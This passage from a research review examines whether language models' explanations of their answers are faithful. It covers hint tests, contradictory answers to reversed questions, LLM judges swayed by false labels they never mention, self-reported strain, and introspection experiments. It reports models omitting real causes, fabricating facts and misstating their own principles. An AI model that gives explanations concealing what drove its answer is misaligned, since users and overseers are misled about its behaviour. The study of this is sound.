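An explanation can leave out a cause without giving a false reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Many parts of a model contribute to each answer at once, so any explanation in ordinary language must leave out most of the process.

Researchers had models answer the same hinted question many times and calculated the chance that at least one explanation in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in attached data or took the form of black squares beside an option, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

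These results show that a model can sometimes give a fuller explanation, but they are less reassuring about the single explanation a user reads. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish, in a single case, between a model that always reasons from the hint and one that is only occasionally open about it. Explanations have to be selective, but a hint that reversed the answer should be among the last things omitted.

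### Reasoning before an answer and explanation after it

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore help produce it, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may not have affected that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and had it answer immediately. If the answer stops changing as more sentences are added, the model had probably already settled on it, and the remaining reasoning is post-hoc. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. Lanham and colleagues also point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, because a model might settle on an answer for some reason and then write that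 reason down.

Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. They had a model reason once without the hint (the old reasoning) and once with it (the new reasoning), then mixed the parts. With P as the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

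Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving the hinted answer when it sees no hint and uses the reasoning it wrote without one. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the chance to 25%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but substituting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises the chance to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the hint's influence therefore passed through the reasoning.

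With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The written reasoning therefore helped change the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made. But when the hint was in the attached data, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, wrote new reasoning that made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint apparently influenced the answer in some other way.

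This is good evidence that reasoning can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but the reasoning is still not a full explanation of the answer. In Newell and Shanks's terms, the written argument may be the proximal cause of the answer and the professor's opinion the distal cause. A reader who finds a mistake in the argument has found something that affected the answer, but would not learn that the model might have argued for a different option if the professor had preferred it.

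A model's written reasoning can also refer to work that the model never wrote out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a university mathematics competition. The problem is to find the whole numbers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model classed the step as invalid.

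### The same answer to opposite questions

When a model's explanation leaves out a hint, we still don't know whether the reasons it did give were the real ones. Arcuschin and colleagues planted no hint and looked instead for sets of reasons that could not all be right. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with the comparison reversed, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?", so that the correct answer was yes to one and no to the other.

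One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

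The researchers asked 15 leading models of the time each question ten times. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

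The lowest rates are hard to interpret because some of the questions are ambiguous. In an earlier version of the study, before the researchers removed more of these questions, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which could explain some or all of the flagged pairs for the best models but not GPT-4o-mini's 13%.

Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. Among the models with enough flagged pairs to analyse, a median of 52% of those pairs had the model changing its facts but not its argument. For example, a model might give the same film different release dates in its two answers. The researchers think that getting a fact right in one version and wrong in the other suggests that the model chose facts to fit an answer. But they had flagged only pairs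 where the model did much better on one version, so mistakes in recall would produce the same pattern. The better evidence is the median of 18% of pairs in which the model kept its facts and changed its argument.

More thinking did not always help. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information. With 64,000 tokens, it declined much less often, made up facts for some of the questions it had declined with the smaller budget, and had slightly more flagged pairs.

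### Judges that follow a label and praise the text

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which popularised LLM judges, lists explanations among the method's advantages because they make a judge's outputs interpretable.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. A false label after each text described its origin, for instance that a person wrote it or that it dated from 1950. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the texts and measured how much the models' choices changed.

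| Labels | Judge and texts | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 points towards 2025 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 points towards 2025 | 0% |
| Human or AI author | Gemma 3 27B, stories | 45 points towards human | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3 235B, stories | 74 points towards educated | 13% |
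| Black or white author | Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 3 points towards white | 46% |

In the last row, Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity in its explanations, although the label had almost no effect on its choices. The students similarly blamed a noisy saw for lowering their ratings when it had not. Removing every judge that mentions a label would therefore not remove the judges whose choices are affected by one.

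The percentages in the final column cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. Even a judge that was fully open about its reasons would not need to mention the label in those cases. The zeros are harder to excuse, especially for Claude 3 Haiku, whose choices between stories depended heavily on the date. A judge might fairly consider the date of a factual answer, which can become outdated, but it should then give the date as one of its reasons.

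These judges wrote their verdict first and a brief reason second, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, reverse the order. Their judges compare two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from older software. Under their method, Proof-Before-Preference, a judge first writes notes on each summary, quoting the document. It then scores and ranks the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit. The researchers report that labels affected these judges much less than judges that did not use the method.

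Tapwal and colleagues also look at cases where a false label leaves the verdict unchanged, and measure how much the explanation changes. If the wording shifts towards what the label suggests, the label has affected the explanation without affecting the verdict. This measure needs a baseline for how much explanations vary between runs with no label, because some of the wording would change anyway.

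Requiring the judge to quote its evidence before giving a verdict resembles the rule for McDonnell and colleagues' search workers, who had to support each judgment with an excerpt. This order gives the judge less freedom to find reasons for a verdict it has already given. A label could still influence which passages the judge quotes, so developers should also hide any labels they do not want it to use.

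### Criteria that do not account for the verdict

Many judges receive a list of criteria and score each one before giving an overall verdict. Researchers can check whether the scores account for the verdict, much as Morris and colleagues compared people's stated weights with their choices. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for four judges on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and their overall verdicts ranged from "much better" to "much worse".

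The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted each judge's verdicts from its own scores:

predicted verdict = constant + (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 5 × score 5)

They also tried a more flexible formula in which the criteria could interact. The share of the variation that the formula fails to explain is:

unexplained share = sum of (verdict − predicted verdict)² / sum of (verdict − average verdict)²

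The unexplained share is 0% if the scores determine the verdict exactly, and 100% if they predict it no better than always guessing the average verdict. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 71% when the model reasoned before judging and 87–91% when it did not.

Some of the unexplained share may be random variation, so a large share does not prove that a hidden cause decided the verdicts. The instructions also told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that gave correctness more weight for code and style more weight for stories would be following its instructions, but it would look inconsistent in an analysis that uses a single set of weights for all subjects. Judges may also interpret the criteria in their own way, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports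 from earlier research.

A small unexplained share would not prove that the criteria determined the verdict either. Feuer and colleagues found that most correlations between scores on supposedly separate criteria were above 0.93. That could happen if a judge formed an overall impression and then scored every criterion to match, as students did when their liking for an instructor affected how they rated his accent. The scores would then predict the verdict well even though they did not determine it.

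Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, treat the unexplained share as a bias and limit the damage it does without identifying its cause. Their method pulls a judge's scores closer together and adds a measured amount of random noise, so that a ranking looks no more certain than the judge's consistency supports.

### A self-report that changes while the task does not

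In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models' reports of how a task is going stay the same when only the wording around the task changes. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they rated their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

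The task was impossible in every run, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. The runs differed in the second tool available to the models. In some, it was described as a way to reset the model's "internal processing state" and recommended for relieving strain. In others, it was described only as a check that the system was working. Neither version of the second tool affected the task.

| Model | Average change in rating after the "reset" tool | After the status tool |
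|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Across the four models, strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the reset tool. This drop was about 0.87 points larger than the one after the status tool, and that difference is the fairer measure of the wording's effect. GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they were already low.

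The models chose when to use each tool, and the instructions for the reset tool were to use it when strain was high. Ratings taken at a peak tend to fall afterwards anyway, so comparing the reset tool with the status tool may not completely remove this effect. Averaging ratings over a whole session avoids the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings averaged 3.01 in runs with the reset tool and 3.65 in runs with the status tool.

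Szeider also varied the tool's description and its reply separately. The description alone lowered ratings by 1.29 points, about as much as the two together. In another condition, Szeider told models to rate only their progress and to ignore talk of strain. Gemini and Grok still reported relief after using the tool, while Opus stopped using it and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to measure.

The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset, with nothing else about them changing. Or the description may have changed their internal processing, and their ratings may have reflected that change accurately, just as a patient who feels better after a sugar pill can truthfully say so. Szeider accepts that the experiment cannot show which happened. The second possibility weakens the claim that the explanations failed a test of faithfulness, because the original scale was for rating ease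 and distress, not progress. In either case, a developer cannot treat a fall in reported strain as a sign that the task is going better.

### How far the comparison with people goes

In the experiments with hints, reversed questions and false labels, models gave plausible explanations that left out a cause, which was also the main result of the older studies on people. A model trained on human writing can draw on the same shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson thought people used, so it could write "clearer and more accurate" under a verdict without any record of what produced the verdict.

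Forgetting is a poor explanation for a model's failure to mention a hint, however. The students who had learned "ocean–moon" had to recall the word pair to connect it with Tide, but a hint usually stays in the model's prompt while it writes its explanation. The model can mention the hint as a possible influence without any special access to its own workings, so an omission reveals little about whether it has such access.

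Researchers can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, and estimate how much the hint matters for that question. Researchers in the 1970s couldn't do this with shoppers choosing stockings, because each shopper could see the stockings for the first time only once. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the estimate still doesn't settle what caused a single answer, but it comes much closer than their experiments could.

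Training may also make models' explanations more misleading than people's. If raters prefer convincing explanations and cannot see what caused an answer, training on their labels rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Szeider suggests this may be why the models' reports followed the wording of the tool. But training on raters' labels can't be the only source of the problem, because Arcuschin and colleagues flagged 3.25% of pairs for a version of Llama that had learned only to predict text, compared with 2.09% for a related version trained to follow instructions.

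Developers can also train models to disclose more. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 method that taught models to acknowledge when cues influenced them and cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the cues in the final test closely resembled those in training, so the models may not have learned to disclose causes that nobody had planted.

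## Whether a model's account of itself predicts what it does

A planted hint can expose an omission only if the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that newer models follow such hints less often, so tests that rely on hints become less informative. Looking for contradictions between a model's answers, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, also becomes less informative as models improve, because better models contradict themselves less. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

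A proposed alternative is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a similar question. If a model says a patient probably has heart disease mainly because of his age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same test results. This method still works on very capable models, because even the best model has to answer yes to some questions and no to others.

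### Measuring what an explanation adds

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor tries again with the explanation in view.
4. The first model answers the similar question, and the researchers check both predictions.

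The score compares the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. Errors fall from 30 in 100 cases to 21, a 30% reduction. This is a net figure, since the explanations might have corrected 12 wrong predictions and changed 3 right ones to wrong. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

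Mayne and colleagues took most of their questions from six datasets of records about people. The models had to predict, for example, whether an employee would soon leave, whether a patient had diabetes, or whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The similar question used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. The researchers also generated a seventh set of questions, about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

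### How much the explanations helped

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. They used five models as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. A person who predicted equally well from those explanations would still misjudge about one similar case in six.

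Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Longer reasoning made little difference. The Qwen models' short explanations to users helped more than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related test, run at about the same time, in which both people and models made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

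A model's explanation can be a good guide to its behaviour even when its answer is wrong. Gemma 3 27B got about half of the questions with known answers right, yet its explanations gave a gain of 34.9%. A doctor who read them could learn how the model would judge the next patient but still not know whether either judgment was correct.

The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving-car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so a reader would have predicted its behavior better without its explanations.

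Some of the improvement came from fewer false predictions that the first model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% of the time with one. An explanation that only made the original answer sound firm could have produced part of this improvement without naming the right cause. The two predictors that were most accurate without explanations gained about 5 percentage points from them, compared with 11–12 for the other three. A reader who already expects small changes not to matter may therefore learn less from explanations than the headline figures suggest.

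### Another model's explanation of the same answer

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible argument for an answer would help a predictor as much as the model's own explanation. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
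|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped more than the substitutes in every family, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Sonnet stressed that her salary was low and her post junior for someone of her age and education. The similar question described an employee with a higher degree and more years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer, but Sonnet did not. All five predictors got both models right when they read each model's own explanation and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

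Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence of privileged access. They note that it also appears in the Gemma models, which write no separate chain of thought to consult. But the advantage is small. Explanations from another model family provided about nine-tenths of the gain, and the rest amounts to at most about one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

The substitute explanations also came from models describing their own answers, so none of those models was trying to work out why the first model had answered as it did. Nisbett and Wilson's observers were trying to explain other people's responses, and Morris and colleagues' observers also saw all of the chooser's decisions. An outside model that studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might explain the next one as well as GPT-5.2 does.

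A model could also beat the substitutes without observing its own reasoning. If training has taught it that new employees tend to leave, it may use that belief to answer the question and again to explain its answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people draw on shared theories in this way, but models' theories may differ. For someone who only wants to predict the model, it makes no difference whether an explanation comes from such a theory or from self-observation. The source matters more when an answer departs from the model's usual theory, because the explanation may still describe that theory.

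### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading it. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one dilemma, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a principle against actively harming others and broke it in the same way, so both models chose the death of the men each time.

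In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation was mainly that she was an executive, and it did not mention her race or marital status. But the model predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman whose record was otherwise the same. Since both race and marital status differed, the comparison cannot show which one mattered.

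Chance could explain some of these reversals, because each model answered each question only once. To estimate the effect of chance, the researchers had two models answer repeatedly and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. That gain would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the models' explanations produced gains of about 35%, so most of the shortfall had a cause other than chance. The label "highly misleading" may still overstate how often explanations mislead, since it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without an explanation.

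In the questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed than when they stayed the same. They were no more common when race, sex or age changed, so the models did not seem to be hiding prejudice systematically. Readers therefore have reason to be wary of explanations about ordinary factors as well as sensitive ones. If a decision depends on a stated principle, the safest check is to reverse the details that should not matter and ask the model again.

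### Prediction without the cause

An explanation can predict behaviour well even when it gives the wrong cause. If an LLM judge always picked the longer answer but gave greater detail as its reason, a reader who believed that reason would still predict most of the judge's choices, because longer answers usually contain more detail.

A high gain is therefore stronger evidence for the stated cause when the similar questions separate it from other possible causes. Mayne and colleagues' pairs do this fairly well for the features in each record, because at most two features differ within a pair. But the same template turned every record in a dataset into text, so the wording and the order of the features stayed the same. If the order influenced a model, as position influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, an explanation could omit that influence and still get a perfect score.

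An explanation that leaves out the actual cause of a model's behavior may be good enough for predicting how the model will treat the next ordinary case, but fixing the model or ruling out an improper influence requires knowing that cause.

### Preferences that researchers put there

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty if they give a model its preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They adapted a method that Jan Betley and colleagues had used to give models broad tendencies, such as seeking risk, and to test whether the models could report them. Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports. They compared the weights the models said they gave to each attribute with the weights their choices showed, as Morris and colleagues did with people.

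The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They used the weights to work out which of two options the character would prefer, and trained the models on 50 such choices per character. The weights never appeared in the training data.

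The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimated weights correlated at 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers showed them pairs of options and asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

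| Correlation between reported and revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports rule out a simple explanation for the second row. Common sense suggests that people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ones, so the models could not have worked out his weights from common sense. They had learned something about the preferences from examples of choices alone, and could describe it.

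For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters as examples of good self-reports, then tested the models on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. The models therefore had to report weights they had never been shown.

Training in self-report also made the models more accurate about choices for which they had been given no special preferences. The researchers asked them to choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and estimated the weights they used from those choices. The training raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

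Part of this improvement may come from the models understanding the question better. They had to answer on a scale from −100 to 100. If a model prefers quiet vacuum cleaners, its weight for noise should be negative, but a model that took the question to be about importance might write 80 instead of −80. Examples of correct answers would fix this misunderstanding without improving the model's knowledge of its preferences. Comparing the weights without their signs would help show how much of the improvement remains when this kind of error is excluded.

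Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training the models on choices might also have taught them to describe the preferences behind those choices without introspecting. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring a decision as it happens. A traveller who knows that he prefers aisle seats can say so without recalling how he picked today's seat. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, have since looked inside models with hidden preferences for signs of faithful self-report.

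Stored self-knowledge would be useful for learning what a model generally values. It would be less useful to someone who wants to know why they were turned down for a loan, because the model may have departed from its usual preferences in that decision. Even with a correlation of 0.75, many of the reported weights could be wrong, so a developer should check any weight that matters by varying the attribute.

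### Predicting one's own answers

Plunkett and colleagues built on an earlier and more direct test of privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, they might ask a model to imagine completing the phrase "Early in 1931, the" and to give the second character of its completion. If the model would write "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct answer is "i". They also asked models whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that brought in more money. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning.

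Before special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers then compared each model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own answers and GPT-4o to predict Llama's answers, using the same number of examples. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. This is a stronger comparison than exchanging explanations, because GPT-4o was trained to predict Llama's behaviour.

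In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave differently without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour, which suggests that it was not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

Song, Hu and Mahowald point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that a model may predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the two differ in training or in what they learn easily. A fairer comparison would use a second model as similar to the first as possible. Two people with the same education and habits can predict each other well without reading each other's minds.

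Even with a perfect outsider for comparison, the test measures whether a model can predict its answer, not whether it knows why it gives that answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might simulate itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but do not count it as introspection in the strong sense, because the model need not represent anything about its own reasoning. Similarly, a person can imagine the display of stockings, predict that they would pick the rightmost pair, and still give the wrong reason for the choice.

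The skill was also narrow. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and training did not help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. A user could reasonably ask a trained model whether it would recommend the short-term or the long-term option in some situation, but putting the model in that situation and observing what it recommends would be more reliable.

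### Reports that keep up with changed behaviour

A developer who trains a model to explain itself has to collect examples from the model before training. Training then changes the model, so the examples describe an earlier version. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied which version the trained model describes.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and asked it how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt. Suppose the original model answers A when a hint points to A, and B without the hint. The correct report is that its answer would change to B. The researchers trained the model on reports like this. They also penalised it for changing its answers to the original questions, but those answers drifted anyway. The model might now answer B with or without the hint, which would make the report it was trained to give false.

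Nobody had shown the trained model its new behaviour, but it usually favoured the report that fitted that behaviour on new questions where the old behaviour called for a different report. It did so 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit, where the prompt could frame the story in the first or third person, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request, where the prompt could describe the user as, say, a fiction writer.

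To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained another copy of the original Qwen model to report on the drifted one. On questions with hints, the copy was right 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model was right about itself about 88% of the time. Both started from the same model, so the comparison largely answers Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection for this task.

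The effect depended on the training. Without the penalty for drift, the model described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. When the researchers replaced some of the correct reports with random wrong ones, the model learned to describe itself only if at least about 70% of the reports were correct. It also learned from reports about a Llama model, even though these matched Qwen's behaviour only 53% of the time at the start, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold alone does not explain this result. Random errors may do more damage than consistent reports about another model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of when the effect appears is incomplete.

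The reports also covered behaviour that the model learned from other training. The researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, but gave it no examples of reports on them. When they asked how its answers would change without a hint, it was right 90.5% of the time.

They found some evidence that the model's answers and reports rely on shared internal processes. They copied internal activity from one question to another and measured how much this changed the model's answer and its report. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across the places they tried, compared with 0.53 in the model without the penalty.

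This suggests that a developer could use one fixed set of examples to keep a model's self-reports up to date through later training, which would take less work than collecting new examples each time. The result isn't reassuring about models without this training. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave a fully correct report only 14–18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single kind of question, and every question named the part of the prompt to consider, so a model that can say whether a hint mattered when asked may still fail to mention it unprompted.

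### Beyond tables and planted hints

The possible causes of a model's answer are easy to list when the input is a table or contains a planted hint, but not in most conversations. When Mayne and colleagues used written questions about social stereotypes instead of records, the gain fell to 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They say extending their measure to free text remains an open problem.

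Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations with chatbots. When a model did something odd, an AI investigator edited the prompt and sampled new responses to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function that picks a random number. It said the function returned values from 2 to 9, but the correct range was 2 to 11. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 responses in 30 to 1 in 30.

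In cases like these, ordinary models' explanations of their behaviour did not help another model predict which edits would change that behaviour. After the researchers trained models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the kind of task was different. That is plausible, because a model explaining a prediction about an employee can choose from about a dozen listed features, whereas almost anything in a long conversation might explain a mistake in code.

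Training worked better when the researchers asked the models a yes-or-no question about one edit, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the response. The skill carried over to conversations from a different source and to planted hints. Earlier results were narrower. Karvonen and colleagues cite one method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary test questions. However, someone has to suspect that the names matter before asking about them, and could then rename them and run the prompt again. People turn to an explanation because they hope it will mention a cause they had not thought of, and the evidence that it will do so is weakest where the possible causes are most varied.

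### Whether faithfulness tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves. Many tests change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. The researchers see three problems with this:

- A model may give different answers and explanations when it sees the same prompt twice.
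- Small changes of wording, even a missing comma, can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation.
- A model may ignore the altered input and answer from what it already knows, or react to the fact that the input looks unnatural.

These are good reasons to distrust a test based on one altered prompt and one response. Researchers can deal with much of the first problem by sampling repeatedly, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 responses to each prompt. Mayne and colleagues reduced the third problem by using real records. They also tried three versions of their instructions with one model and found no significant difference in the gain, but this is a limited test of whether wording matters.

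Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the test works when it shows that a model ignores the part of the input its explanation cites, because the explanation is then wrong. They also leave out tests based on prediction because they consider these rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Their objections therefore apply only partly to Mayne and colleagues' work, although they cite it among the studies of faithfulness.

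They go further and say that language models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs. The experiments with trained models count against such a blanket claim. Guo and colleagues' model described its new behaviour better than a copy trained to describe that behaviour, which a model with no such access should not be able to do. The claim is more reasonable as a default assumption about a model that nobody has trained or tested for self-report.

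Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's self-explanation as an argument for people to check. If a model says a patient's glucose is high, a doctor can check that and decide whether it supports a diagnosis of diabetes, without knowing whether the glucose level influenced the model. But this advice doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a model used an applicant's race. The auditor has to change the race in the application, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's answers over many runs.

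## Checking a model's report against its internal computation

An auditor who changes the race in an application can learn whether race affected a model's answer, but not where the model's explanation came from. Researchers with access to the model itself can look further, because they can record any of the calculations that make up the model, change it, and run the same prompt again. They can do this while the model answers and while it explains the answer, then compare the two. Nobody can do this with a person. Split-brain patients come closest, because their doctors know which connection the surgeons cut. Singh and colleagues point out that studies of people have to infer the mechanism from behaviour.

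### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers replace part of the model with an approximation made of 30 million "features". Each feature responds to something people can often recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then map which features activated which others to produce the answer.

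They found two paths running in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at a sum near 92.
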